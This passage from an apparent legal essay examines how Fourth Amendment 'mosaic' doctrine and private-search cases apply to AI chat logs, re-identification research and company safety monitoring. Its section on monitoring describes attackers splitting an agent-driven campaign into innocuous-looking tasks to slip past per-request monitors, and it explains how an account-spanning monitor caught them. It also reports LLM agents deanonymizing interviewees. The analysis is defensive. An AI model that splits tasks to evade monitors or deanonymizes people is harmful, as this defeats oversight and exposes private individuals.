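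Aerial surveillance in Baltimore then tested the theory. Police hired planes that photographed about 90% of the city for some 12 hours a day during a six-month trial, according to Yu, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. People and vehicles appeared only as "pixelated dots", which analysts could follow to and from the scene of a crime. The programme kept its images for 45 days. *En Banc Court Shoots Down Aerial Surveillance Program* (2021) reports that a divided panel of appeals judges found this was not a search, reasoning that the police were briefly tracking anonymous dots in public.

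The full Fourth Circuit reversed that ruling by eight votes to seven in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). Chief Judge Roger Gregory's majority opinion held that police conducted a search when they accessed the data, because they could deduce private facts from the whole of people's movements. The images showed people only as dots, but a dot that leaves the same house every morning is fairly easy to identify. The planes could not track people at night, but 45 days of daytime images still gave police far more information than they could have gathered by tailing people.

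By then the surveillance trial had ended and the city had deleted most of the images. The city asked the court to dismiss the case as moot, but Justia's *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) explains that the plaintiffs still had something to win because the police had kept the data that proved useful.

### One prompt, one day and ninety days

One of the two alternatives to the mosaic theory is to judge each step alone, which Kerr calls the "sequential approach" and considers the foundation of existing law. If an officer puts a key in a lock and then opens the door, a court decides separately whether each act was a search. Under this approach, actions that are not searches individually do not become a search when combined.

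The other alternative is to protect a whole category of data, or forbid a whole method of surveillance, from the first item. In *Katz*, the Court treated federal agents' recording at a phone booth as a search from the start, without allowing them a few minutes of listening first. Kerr regards this as a version of the sequential approach, since a court still looks at each step alone and decides that every step is a search. This section treats the two separately because they can lead to opposite results for the same data.

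Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long to fast before a blood test. Later that day the user asks for train times to a hospital, help with telling a manager about an absence, and a pasta recipe. Over ninety days the user also describes symptoms, test results, debts and arguments at home. The police obtain some of this from the company without a warrant. Assume also that the court considers a single prompt too slight to protect by itself, so that the approaches give different results.

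| What the police obtain | Judging each step alone | Mosaic theory | Protecting the whole category |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | No search | Probably no search | Search |
| One day of prompts | No search | Unclear: four prompts suggest a hospital visit but not the reason for it | Search |
| Ninety days of prompts | No search, because each prompt is still unprotected | Search | Search |

If the court instead decides that each prompt is private, every row in the table counts as a search even when each step is judged alone, so the mosaic theory doesn't change the result. This is the more likely outcome for the text of ordinary chats. The table is more useful for records with weaker protection, such as login times.

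The top and bottom rows are intuitive under the mosaic theory. The middle row is harder because the court needs a way to decide when the prompts add up to a search. It could count days, but one person sends 200 prompts in an afternoon and another sends one a week. It could count prompts, but twenty prompts asking for recipes reveal less than one containing a confession. Or it could judge what the prompts revealed, but then the officer would not know whether a warrant was needed until after reading them.

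### Kerr's objections and the replies

Kerr accepts the theory's aim. He thinks courts have long adjusted Fourth Amendment rules when technology gives the police, or criminals, a large new advantage, and he agrees that computers give the police one. But he thinks the mosaic theory is a bad way to adjust the rules, because it requires courts to answer four sets of questions that have no good answers.

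**What is the standard?** Ginsburg compared what the police did with what a stranger on the street might do, Alito compared it with what people expect of police, and Sotomayor considered what the government could find out. Alito's test is especially hard to apply to AI records because hardly anyone knows what police usually obtain from AI companies. Kerr suspects that most people get their ideas about investigations from television. If he is right, popular crime dramas could change people's constitutional rights under this test. It is also unclear whether the search happens when the government collects, combines or analyses the data.

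A court applying the mosaic theory would have to decide which observations to count together. If a tracker switches on for one hour a day over 28 days, a court could call that 28 days of tracking or 28 hours. Police might track someone for five days, give up, and track the same person for three more days several years later. They might combine a tracker with phone records and a camera outside a nightclub, as they did with Jones. State and federal agents might each stay just under the limit without knowing about the other.

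A court judging whether the search was reasonable would find the particularity requirement hard to apply. A warrant must describe the place to be searched, and a month of someone's movements has no obvious place to describe. The court would also have to decide what officers need probable cause to believe. In 2011 a magistrate in Maryland refused a warrant to locate a fugitive because the fugitive's location, though useful for making an arrest, was not itself evidence of a crime.

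The mosaic theory leaves the remedy unclear. If seven days of tracking is a search and police track someone for ten, a court could exclude all ten days of evidence or only the last three. If officers saw a crime on the second day, they were acting lawfully at the time, and it would be strange if their later tracking made that observation unlawful. When several suspects share several cars, it also isn't clear which of them can object to which tracker.

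The early replies were weak. Kerr quotes one group of supporters who wrote that solving such puzzles "is why we have judges". The law professor Christopher Slobogin proposed definite rules, with limits such as 20 minutes and 48 hours, but as a model statute rather than a reading of the Constitution.

The Court later answered some of the questions in *Carpenter*. It said that the search occurred when the government obtained the records, even though a phone company had compiled them, and that police would generally need a warrant. In 2012, Kerr doubted that a warrant for a mosaic could be specific enough. Kerr (2026) partly answers that doubt in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, filed in *Chatrie*. He argues that judges can write valid warrants for new kinds of surveillance by limiting them in time and space, as courts did for hidden microphones and beepers. He was defending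 geofence warrants, but the same method would work for a month of one person's locations or prompts.

The grouping objection has held up better. *Masterpiece or Mess* (Fairbanks, 2021), a survey of rulings after *Carpenter*, shows that courts disagree about how much phone location data amounts to a search. The highest court in Massachusetts set the limit at six hours. It said it wanted a clear rule but never explained why six hours was the right limit. A South Carolina court found that five days was a search, while a New York court found that two days was not.

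Tokson, in *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter*, replies that almost every area of law involves drawing lines, and that judges seem able to draw this one, for example between a month of GPS tracking and a single internet address. He also distinguishes a strong form of the theory from a weak one. Under the strong form, a court considers everything the government already knows about a person. If police know that John sees a podiatrist and eats pretzels, looking at his utility bills might add enough to become a search. Under the weak form, a court considers only how much data one kind of surveillance collects. Tokson agrees with Kerr that the strong form is unworkable, but defends the weak one.

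Tokson supported his view with a count of court opinions in 2020. In 71 of the 139 opinions that applied *Carpenter* to reach a new conclusion about a search, judges accepted that the amount of data mattered. They expressly analysed the amount in 45 of those and discussed it as a key factor in the other 26. None of the remaining 68 opinions rejected weighing the amount. Tokson separately found three opinions that rejected the "mosaic theory" by name, two of them from the same case.

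The count shows that courts could use the weak form without the law becoming unworkable. It is weaker evidence that they agreed with it. The 68 other opinions were often short or decided on other grounds, and, as Tokson acknowledges, a judge who disliked the idea could simply avoid it. The count also doesn't resolve Kerr's complaint that the lines were arbitrary. Arbitrary limits, such as speed limits, are tolerable when everyone knows them in advance, but legislatures usually set such limits, and here a suspect's rights depended on which court heard the case.

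Kerr also worried that constitutional protection would discourage Congress from writing better rules. Congress passed a financial privacy law in 1978 after the Supreme Court refused to protect bank records in *Miller*, and he thought it might have felt less need to do so if the Court had partly protected them. This is plausible, but he conceded that his evidence was slight. It was mainly two bills on location privacy that stalled after *Jones*.

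### Chatrie and the end of the grace period

In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court had to decide the question it left open in *Carpenter*, because the police had obtained only two hours of Okello Chatrie's movements. The government argued that two hours reveal little about anyone's life, since a single stop at a doctor's office, for example, doesn't show why the person went. Justice Elena Kagan described this as a request for a "grace period" and rejected it for several reasons.

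Short records can be very revealing. One trip to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer is private even if it never happens again. Because police choose the place and time, they can also pick out events that people might want to keep private, such as a political rally.

Kagan then objected to the idea of a minimum amount. She wrote that the Court had never made Fourth Amendment protection depend on whether an intrusion "goes too far". The search in *Katz* recorded only 18 minutes of conversation. In *Chatrie* the government had conceded that following someone into a private home for two hours would "probably" be a search, but said this didn't matter because Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan answered that officers can't know whether someone went home before they look.

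The argument most relevant to AI logs concerned the database. The police took two hours of data from a record of everywhere Chatrie's phone had been, and they could choose those two hours afterwards, when they knew which ones they wanted. Kagan called this "more a practical benefit to the government than a limit on its intrusive powers". In her view, the danger was that the government could access a record of all of a person's movements, and requesting only a small part of it did not remove that danger.

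In a footnote she also raised several of the questions Kerr had been asking since 2012. If police could obtain six hours of data without a warrant, an officer could request the morning's data, wait half an hour and request the afternoon's. If state and federal agents were both investigating, they might be able to obtain twelve hours between them.

Alito, dissenting, defended the distinction he had drawn in *Jones*. He agreed that line-drawing is difficult but thought that *Carpenter* had made it unavoidable, and that two hours fell on the permitted side of any sensible line. Kagan had joined his *Jones* opinion in 2012, though that case concerned a car on public roads, whereas people also carry phones indoors. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, asked why obtaining two hours of phone data should be a search when having an officer follow the same person for two hours is not.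 Kagan would have to reply that the officer must decide to follow someone beforehand and stay outside the house. That explains why the methods differ in general, but it is less satisfying when the phone's owner spent the two hours on public streets.

On one reading, *Chatrie* ended the mosaic theory. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, whose lawyers litigated the case, told defence counsel that the decision "erases the notion" that short-term location surveillance isn't a search. Kerr's brief had urged the Court to reject both the distinction between short and long periods and the theory behind it. The Court did so, but rejected his view that there had been no search. In effect, it protected the whole category, as it had in *Katz*, which is what Kerr had recommended in 2012 for cases where the law had to expand.

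On another reading, the Court kept the concern behind the theory and dropped only the threshold. Kagan's argument about the database depends on aggregation as much as Ginsburg's did, but Ginsburg looked at how much data the police had collected, while Kagan looked at how much they could have chosen from. Kagan's approach is in tension with *United States v. Karo* (1984), which said that the Court had never treated potential invasions of privacy as searches. The two are compatible because the police in *Chatrie* did obtain some data. The size of the database explains why obtaining even a little data was a search, but the ability to obtain it was not a search in itself.

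The second reading is closer to what Kagan wrote. If she had cared only about the two hours themselves, she would have had no reason to discuss a "virtual panopticon". But on either reading, a defendant in a location-history case no longer has to show that the police took enough data to complete a mosaic.

In the example of the ninety-day chat log, a prosecutor who requests only the prompt about the blood test can no longer assume that one prompt is too little to count as a search, because the police would be choosing it from everything else the user had typed. A chat log is less comprehensive than Location History, especially for someone who uses a chatbot twice a month, but an agent that reads its user's mailbox and calendar comes closer. Courts will probably have to decide whether a request is a search for each kind of service as a whole, since a rule that protected only heavy users would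 bring back the problem of counting observations.

Protecting categories of records also requires courts to draw lines, because they must decide what each category covers. Alito pressed this problem. He asked whether the police now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments, and whether location data from a mobile payment service counts as a location record or a bank record. He also observed that a single company may now hold all of these. Kagan's approach is easier for an officer to follow once a court has ruled on a category, but before that it offers little more certainty than the mosaic theory did.

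### Where the amount may still matter

The Court's holding in *Chatrie* covers phone location records. The Court distinguished *Knotts* without overruling it, so the police may still observe some things in small quantities without conducting a search. For those things, a court may still need to decide how much observation amounts to a search.

Camera footage is the clearest case. A police camera that catches someone crossing a street records only what any passer-by could see, but a network that follows the same person for weeks is much closer to the Baltimore planes. Fairbanks found that some courts applied the mosaic theory to licence-plate readers and to cameras on utility poles, although others refused to apply it to pole cameras. The defence lawyers' association now argues that even brief use of plate readers may be a search. That seems a stretch for a single sighting on a public road,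 because Kagan stressed that phones, unlike the car in *Knotts*, go into private places.

The *metadata* in an AI safety log, meaning data about a message other than its contents, raises a similar problem. The time of a prompt, or the address of a server that an agent contacted, resembles the dialled numbers that the Court left unprotected in *Smith*. A single contact with a clinic's booking server reveals little, but ninety days of contacts might show a course of treatment, including how often the user went and when the treatment ended. If a court considers each contact unprotected, the user will need some version of the mosaic theory to object to the whole list.

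Internet addresses are harder to classify, because they can also show roughly where a device was. Google used them, among other signals, to build Location History. A user could therefore argue that a long series of login addresses from a phone is a location record, which *Chatrie* protects from the first entry. A prosecutor would answer that the addresses are less precise and that the company collected them only to run its service. But the phone company records protected in *Carpenter* had both of those features, so this argument may not succeed.

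Usage counts have the weakest claim to protection. A company's count of the prompts an account sent last month is an ordinary business record, like the units on an electricity bill. Hourly counts over ninety days could reveal more, even though they contain no prompts. They could show when a user sleeps, or that someone who used to stop at eleven has begun talking to a chatbot until four in the morning. *Chatrie* makes it unnecessary to ask whether such patterns are enough for a search when the data is phone locations, but leaves the question open for almost everything else.

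The amount of data also matters when a court that has found a search decides whether it was lawful. Kagan wrote that particularity typically depends on matters such as how large an area and how long a period a warrant covers. If the suspected crime took an afternoon, a judge can approve a warrant for one prompt and refuse a warrant for ninety days of prompts, even after deciding that obtaining either is a search.

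## What AI logs reveal when they are combined

The mosaic theory and Justice Kagan's argument about databases in *Chatrie* both rest on the premise that records reveal more together than separately. Someone who combines AI logs might identify the person behind a record with no name on it. They might also infer a trait the person never stated, such as an illness or a religion, or reconstruct a routine, such as when the person sleeps and which days they spend at a hospital.

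Each of these can happen without the others. A stranger reading the ninety-day chat log could work out that its author goes to hospital every Tuesday without learning who the author is. An AI company usually knows who the user is before it analyses any logs, because it has their account data. Research on identification therefore matters most when a company gives contractors or researchers logs without names, and for bystanders who have no account.

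### The arithmetic of identification

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) has a primer for web users that explains the usual calculation, which measures each fact about a person in *bits*. Each bit halves the number of people who could fit the description. A fact true of a share *p* of the population carries −log₂(*p*) bits. Singling out one of 330 million people, roughly the population of the United States, takes about 28.3 bits.

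Suppose a log without a name shows that its author lives in a town of 30,000, does a job that 1 in 2,000 people do, and has a trait that 1 in 20 people share, such as being vegetarian.

| Fact | Share of people it fits | Bits | Expected number of people left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Everyone | 0 | 330,000,000 |
| Lives in the town | 1 in 11,000 | 13.4 | 30,000 |
| Does the job | 1 in 2,000 | 11.0 | 15 |
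| Has the trait | 1 in 20 | 4.3 | 0.75 |

The three facts add up to 28.7 bits, which leaves an expected 0.75 residents, besides the log's author, who would fit by chance. Although that is fewer than one, the probability that nobody else fits is only about 47%. Adding the author's sex and month of birth would divide the 0.75 by 24 and raise that probability to about 97%.

All this assumes that the facts are independent, so that knowing one tells you nothing about the others, but real facts are often related. If the job is running a paper machine and the town has a paper mill, 300 residents might do it instead of 15. The job then carries 6.6 bits instead of 11, and 15 people fit the whole description. Dependence can also make the author easier to identify, since a marine biologist in a desert town may be the only one for a hundred miles. The correct method is to ask how common each new fact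 is among the people who still fit. In EFF's example, being a Capricorn normally carries 3.58 bits, but only 1.63 if you already know that the person was born in December, and none if you know the birthday.

Cook calculates in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* that an American's postcode, sex and date of birth carry 29.7 bits if they are independent, which should be about enough to single out everyone in the country. Using data from the 1990 census, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that they single out 87%. Adding up bits can therefore show fairly well whether most people in a population can be singled out, but it can't establish that a particular person can be.

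A few words in a log can be enough to identify someone. The woman whose email the agent read in the clinic errand appears in the log as the user's sister. If the account names the user, that description fits only one or two people in the world, so she can be identified without her town or job.

### From phone records to search histories

A few observations can be enough to single someone out. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) studied fifteen months of phone location records for 1.5 million people, which gave each person's position by the hour, to the nearest phone mast. Four randomly chosen places and times were enough to single out 95% of the people. Making the records coarser made this only slightly harder.

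Critics replied that 1.5 million people is a small population, and one estimated that only about 1% of people would be unique among some 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested this by drawing larger and larger samples from a dataset of a million people, and found that uniqueness fell slowly as the samples grew. Using a model, they estimated that 93% of people would be unique in a population of 60 million, again with four points, though the lower bound they could prove was only 22%. They also found that treating people's locations as independent random picks from the map overstated uniqueness, because people mostly move among a few neighbouring places.

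A person can be unique in a dataset without being identified. Naming someone from four points requires knowing from another source where that person was on four occasions. Phone records also track people's movements far more closely than most chat logs do, and neither study measured anything like an agent's trajectory.

The AOL case involved records much more like prompts. In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by more than 650,000 users over three months for academic research. It had replaced each user's screen name with a number. Within days Barbaro and Zeller (2006), in *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, traced one number to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, homes sold in a particular subdivision and several people called Arnold.

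The number was meant to protect her, but it also linked her searches. If AOL had given every search a new number, her searches for landscapers and for people named Arnold would have been scattered among 20 million unconnected lines. A name in a single search would still have been visible, but it would not have led to her other searches.

The reporters also found that someone can correctly identify a person from their searches and still draw the wrong conclusion about them. Arnold had searched for hand tremors, dry mouth and bipolar disorder, and anyone reading those searches might have thought she was seriously ill. She told the reporters that she often looked up medical conditions for worried friends. People also ask chatbots questions on behalf of others, and a monitor that reads only the questions can't reliably tell when they are doing so.

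One case can't show how common the problem was. AOL's spokesman knew of no other users identified by then, and two reporters had to do some legwork to identify this one.

### What language models changed

Language models can now do that work. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some details redacted, in which its AI interviewer had asked professionals how they use AI at work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took the 125 interviews with scientists and used a model to find the 24 that mentioned published work. An agent with web search then looked for the publications and found the right ones for six interviews. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Finding a single-author thesis identified the scientist, though finding a paper with several authors sometimes only reduced the number of possible people.

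Li told Anthropic, which replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that it regarded the redactions as a courtesy rather than a safeguard. That is a fair answer about consent if participants understood how little the redactions would hide, but in giving it Anthropic also conceded that the redactions weren't protecting anyone.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, ran their own agent on 33 of the same scientists and judged that it identified nine correctly and two wrongly. Nobody outside Anthropic has the right answers, so the researchers also built tests with answers they could check. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, summarised what each user had posted, and asked an agent to identify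 each one. The agent named 226 of them correctly (67%) and was right in 90% of the cases where it gave a name. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

Two of their other experiments bear more directly on aggregation. In one, they split each Reddit film fan's posts into two sets, as if the fan had two accounts, and used models to match the sets from opinions about films alone. With the method tuned so that 90% of its matches were correct, it matched 3.1% of users whose two sets had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more, so combining opinions made users much easier to identify. In the other experiment, they used models to find the forum accounts of known LinkedIn users. Increasing the number of possible accounts from 1,000 to 89,000 reduced the share found only from 68% to 55%, which suggests that being one of many users gives less protection than one might expect.

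The researchers say their figures probably overstate success against people who are trying to stay anonymous. Someone who puts a LinkedIn link on a forum profile isn't hiding, and may write more freely about jobs and projects. The interview results may also overstate success, because the interviewer asked scientists to describe their research in detail.

Identification rates in *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) vary widely. Wen and Li tried to identify the people in all 1,250 Anthropic interviews and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. That is a minimum, because it excludes correct guesses that nobody could confirm. They then had a model write 822 imitation interviews based on real people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit and had public web pages. The best models identified the person behind about 48% of these. This figure is probably too high, since the researchers chose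 people with public information online and built the interviews from it.

When Wen and Li masked the named people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that models had been able to identify, at least one model still identified 85.3% of the interviews. Instructing the models to respect privacy worked better, cutting average accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the agent had already found it while searching. A safety log that stored the whole trajectory would contain the name in those cases, even though the user never saw it.

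These experiments do not measure how many people someone could identify from an AI company's logs. The company can identify its own account holders without an agent. If it removed the names and passed the logs on, the risk would depend on what people had typed, and ordinary chats contain less about published work and more about home life than interviews with scientists do. None of the experiments tested whether bystanders could be identified. It would be unwise to apply either the 3.4% or the 67% to a provider's users, but an attempt now costs a few dollars at most, so a company can't rely on the effort involved to deter outsiders.

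### Inferring traits and routines

The evidence on inferred traits is better, because researchers have tested real chat histories. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who donated them and reported their age, gender and country. The researchers removed messages in which people described themselves outright, such as "as a single mother". They then asked Llama 3.3, a freely available model from 2024, to guess the three traits from the remaining messages.

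They scored the guesses with F1, which is 1 when a model finds every member of each group and mislabels nobody. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 respectively. Language partly explains the country score, since many Brazilians were identifiable because they wrote in Portuguese.

The model's errors followed stereotypes. It treated technical questions as a sign that the user was a man and fluent English as a sign that the user was American. It labelled nearly half of the women as men and did not put any of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the correct age group. If a safety team's monitor or reviewer relies on such guesses, people who don't fit the stereotypes will have false traits recorded in their files, which is a separate danger from exposure.

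In the same study, combining more of a user's messages did little to help the model infer gender or country. When the model settled on the correct answer, it typically needed only the first 5% of the user's messages, the smallest portion tested. Age was harder to infer, and a correct guess typically took 70% of the history to settle. A company that cut its logs from a year to a month would therefore hide some things about its users but not others.

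Zaman and Garimella also compared chats with Google and YouTube histories, which 212 of the Indian participants donated. The chats gave the best guesses about age, education and voting preference, while searches were better for gender, religion and income. This suggests that a company holding both chats and searches would learn more than it could from either alone, although the researchers tested each source separately.

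Routines become visible only when many events are combined. Early work on this also used phone data. *Measuring Large-Scale Social Networks with High Resolution* describes a study by Song and colleagues of three months of phone records from 50,000 people. The study put the upper limit on how accurately any method could predict their movements at 93%. The limit is high because people keep going back to the same places. *Patterns, Entropy, and Predictability of Human Mobility and Life* (Qin, Verkasalo and colleagues, 2012) used smartphone data to identify important places, such as homes and workplaces, and then sorted each person's days into regular patterns.

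Newer systems try to do this with much less data. *LogToPersona* (2026) infers a person's demographics, lifestyle and routine from the apps they used and the actions they took on a phone in a single day. But one day's record can't show, for example, whether someone who visited a hospital goes every week or went only once. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), which studies how people react to such inferences, comes closer to an AI company's position. Its tool reads up to 100 of a user's recent ChatGPT conversations and infers health status, relationships, habits and goals. The tool reads at most four messages from each conversation because reading everything would have been too slow and expensive during an interview, but that constraint doesn't apply to a company that already runs a monitor over every conversation.

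An agent with access to a calendar makes much of this unnecessary. The calendar states the routine, and the trajectory holds a copy.

### Why safety teams want the same links

AI companies combine records because some misuse can't be detected from a single record. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as the reason the company temporarily keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models, even for business customers who had arranged for it to keep nothing. One of its examples is an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through, when any single variation may look like clumsy phrasing. Another is an espionage or extortion campaign in which each step can resemble ordinary technical work.

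Attackers have already run such a campaign. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes how they used Anthropic's coding agent against thirty targets around the world. They split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work, and Anthropic uncovered it by combining evidence from separate sessions.

The arithmetic of identification also explains why a monitor that scores each request separately misses an attacker whose requests are only slightly suspicious on their own. Suppose one user in a million is an attacker, and attackers are twice as likely as other users to send a certain kind of request. One such request raises the odds that its sender is an attacker to two in a million, which is too low to justify a second look. If the requests are independent, each further one doubles the odds again, so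 they reach about one in a thousand after ten requests and about even after twenty. A monitor that scores each request separately would still put the odds at two in a million for every one of the twenty.

Combined logs can also mislead when several entries have the same cause. A professional who tests companies' security will send twenty suspicious-looking requests for one innocent reason, so the last nineteen add much less evidence of wrongdoing than they would if they were independent. A monitor that treated them as independent would wrongly flag that person with high confidence.

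Brown and colleagues built a monitor that combines evidence across accounts. An ordinary monitor scores each request for suspicion, and the system groups the request with similar ones from other users. When a group accumulates enough suspicion, a second model reads its most suspicious requests together and decides whether they belong to one operation. In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 65.8% of the attack campaigns, while wrongly refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. The best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false alarm rate.

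That improvement is real but not overwhelming, and it shrank as the researchers added more harmless traffic. Real services have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each attack. The researchers had not designed the monitor to catch people trying to talk a model out of its safeguards, but it did, because those people reused similar wording across accounts.

This monitor groups requests by similarity rather than by user, which reveals less about each person. It would put the question about fasting before a blood test with thousands of strangers' questions about blood tests, not with the same user's requests about debts and arguments at home. It could still expose a group, such as everyone asking how to organise a union, if someone decided the group was suspicious.

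Looking for similar requests isn't always enough to detect misuse. A fraud might involve sorting a list of employees, translating a web form and writing a polite reminder about an invoice, and these requests have nothing in common except the person making them. To connect them, a company has to link requests by account, payment card or device. The same method also links an ordinary user's requests about a blood test, a train to the hospital and an excuse for their manager. The company can't limit it to attackers, because it doesn't know who they are until it has linked the requests. It could replace names with account numbers, but AOL did that in the search logs it released in 2006, and reporters still identified a user from her searches.

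## When a company's own monitoring counts as the government's

Police would probably need a warrant to link a customer's AI requests by account, payment card and device. An AI company does not need one, because the Fourth Amendment does not restrict a *private search*, meaning a search by a private party acting on its own behalf. The Amendment can still apply to what the company finds if it was acting as the government's agent, or if officers who receive its report search further than it did.

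### A burgled office and a broken parcel

The rule comes from *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921). After a business group dismissed J. C. McDowell, its representatives forced open the safe and desk in his office and took his private papers. They gave some of them to the Justice Department, which was considering a fraud prosecution. The Supreme Court let the government keep the papers because no official had taken part in the break-in. Justice Louis Brandeis objected in dissent to the government's use of stolen papers. An AI company is in a much stronger position than McDowell's former employers because it reads records on its own servers under terms its users have accepted.

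Later cases dealt with what officers may do with the material once they have it. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a carrier delivered packages of film to the wrong company, whose employees opened them and could tell from the labels what kind of films they were. FBI agents then watched the films on a projector without a warrant. The Court ruled against the government, mainly because the employees had seen only the labels.

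In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), a forklift had damaged a parcel at a Federal Express depot. Staff opened it and found a taped tube holding four plastic bags, one inside another, with white powder in the innermost. They put everything back and called federal drug agents, who took the bags out again without a warrant. The Court held that this was not a search because the agents could be virtually certain of finding nothing important beyond what the staff had described. An agent also tested a trace of the powder, which the staff had not done. The Court held that this was not a search either, because the test could show only whether the powder was cocaine, and nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in that fact.

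Suppose the sister's email in the clinic errand also says that her husband has threatened to kill her if she stays away. A monitor flags the email, a reviewer reads it along with a few surrounding turns, and the company sends those turns to the police. Under *Jacobsen*, the officer who reads them does not conduct a search, because the reviewer has already seen everything in them. If the company instead attaches the whole trajectory, an officer who scrolls on to the user's calendar sees more than the reviewer did, which is closer to what the agents with the projector did.

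Courts disagree about how much police may search without a warrant after a private person has looked at some of the material. In *United States v. Runyan* (2001), the Fifth Circuit allowed police to examine more files on a disk than the private searchers had opened. In *United States v. Lichtenberger* (2015), the Sixth Circuit held that an officer had searched too much of a laptop because he couldn't be virtually certain of seeing only what the owner's girlfriend had seen. The stricter *Lichtenberger* rule suits a chat account better, since reading one conversation about a threat doesn't show what the user's other conversations contain.

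### When encouragement is enough

A private party becomes the government's agent if the government is involved enough in its search. An order to search would plainly be enough, but *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) shows that an order isn't necessary. Federal regulations required railways to test crews for alcohol and drugs after major accidents, and allowed but did not require them to test employees who had broken certain safety rules. The Supreme Court treated even the optional tests as the government's. The regulations overrode state laws and union agreements that might have prevented testing, forbade railways to bargain away their power to test, and gave the government a right to some of the results. Employees who refused a test had to leave duty. The Court concluded that the government had made plain its "strong preference for testing" and its desire to share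 in the results.

The Court then upheld the warrantless tests because their purpose was to prevent accidents rather than to prosecute anyone. So a company's monitoring could count as the government's and still be lawful.

Lower courts usually ask whether the government knew of the search and encouraged it, and whether the private party meant to help the police or had its own purposes. AI companies have several purposes of their own, such as keeping customers, avoiding lawsuits and stopping attacks on their systems. If a reviewer reads the sister's email for those reasons and then calls the police, the search is still private, even if the police find it useful.

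The closest precedents concern child sexual abuse material. Federal law requires online providers to report such material when they find it, but not to look for it. In *United States v. Stevenson* (2013), the Eighth Circuit held that a reporting duty does not by itself make a provider the government's agent when it chooses to scan files. The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result in *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), even though Yahoo had repeatedly shared its findings with federal investigators.

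Providers send these reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which is formally a private charity. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email to a known abuse image. AOL forwarded the email unopened to NCMEC, where an analyst viewed it and all four images. Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on the Tenth Circuit, held that NCMEC was a government body, or at least the government's agent, because statutes gave it powers and duties that ordinary charities lack. He also held that the analyst had gone further than AOL, which had not looked at the email or the other attachments. If Congress set up a similar clearing house for violent threats found in AI logs, its staff would probably have to obey the Fourth Amendment, even if it were formally a charity.

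### Flags that no person has read

Gorsuch left open what would have happened if the analyst had opened only the matched image, and appeals courts have since disagreed about this. The software in these cases computes a *hash* of the new file, a short code that is the same for identical files. It then compares that code with the codes of images that someone has already viewed and classified, without anyone at the company opening the new file.

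In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), the Fifth Circuit held that police may open a matched file without a warrant. The Sixth Circuit agreed in *United States v. Miller* (2020), which is unrelated to the bank-records case of the same name. Both courts considered the match reliable enough to make an officer virtually certain what the file shows, so that opening it only confirms what the company has reported.

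The Ninth Circuit rejected this in *United States v. Wilson* (2021). Google had forwarded four matched attachments with a label for the general type of abuse, and an agent opened them. The court held that the agent learned more than Google had told him, because he saw what the images showed. A California appeals court had already reached the opposite result in a state prosecution of the same man. The Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth in *United States v. Maher* (2024), though it admitted the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. It also thought the match might well have justified a warrant.

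Even courts that trust hash matches have little reason to treat an AI monitor's flag the same way. A hash match identifies a copy of something a person has already seen, whereas a monitor scores text that nobody but the user has read and can wrongly flag a draft thriller as a real plan. If a company forwards a conversation only because a model gave it a high score, the officer who opens it will be the first person other than the user to read it and can't be virtually certain what it contains. A court that protects chat logs should therefore treat opening the conversation as a search.

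Unlike a hash, a model can also write a summary. An officer who reads only the summary stays within what the company reported, and a summary that quotes a threat could easily support a warrant for the rest of the conversation. A prosecutor might argue that a model that processed every word examined the conversation more thoroughly than the Federal Express staff examined the parcel. I doubt that argument would succeed, because the officer's certainty would depend on the model's accuracy, which is hard to establish for unusual conversations.

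A company can avoid this problem by having an employee read exactly what it sends. This helps protect the user from the monitor's mistakes, but it means one more stranger reads the conversation. OpenAI says it does roughly this. The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* quotes the company as saying that its systems escalate threats to life for "limited human review". It is less clear whether a person reviewed the conversation before an August 2026 arrest in Florida. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says OpenAI's automated system detected a man's plan to kill his former girlfriend and reported it to the FBI, but doesn't mention a reviewer.

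Police may also search without a warrant when they reasonably believe that someone is in imminent danger. An officer who receives the sister's email an hour after she sent it could probably read the whole trajectory to find out where she is. The officer would have a much weaker justification if the email were six months old.

### What a company may volunteer

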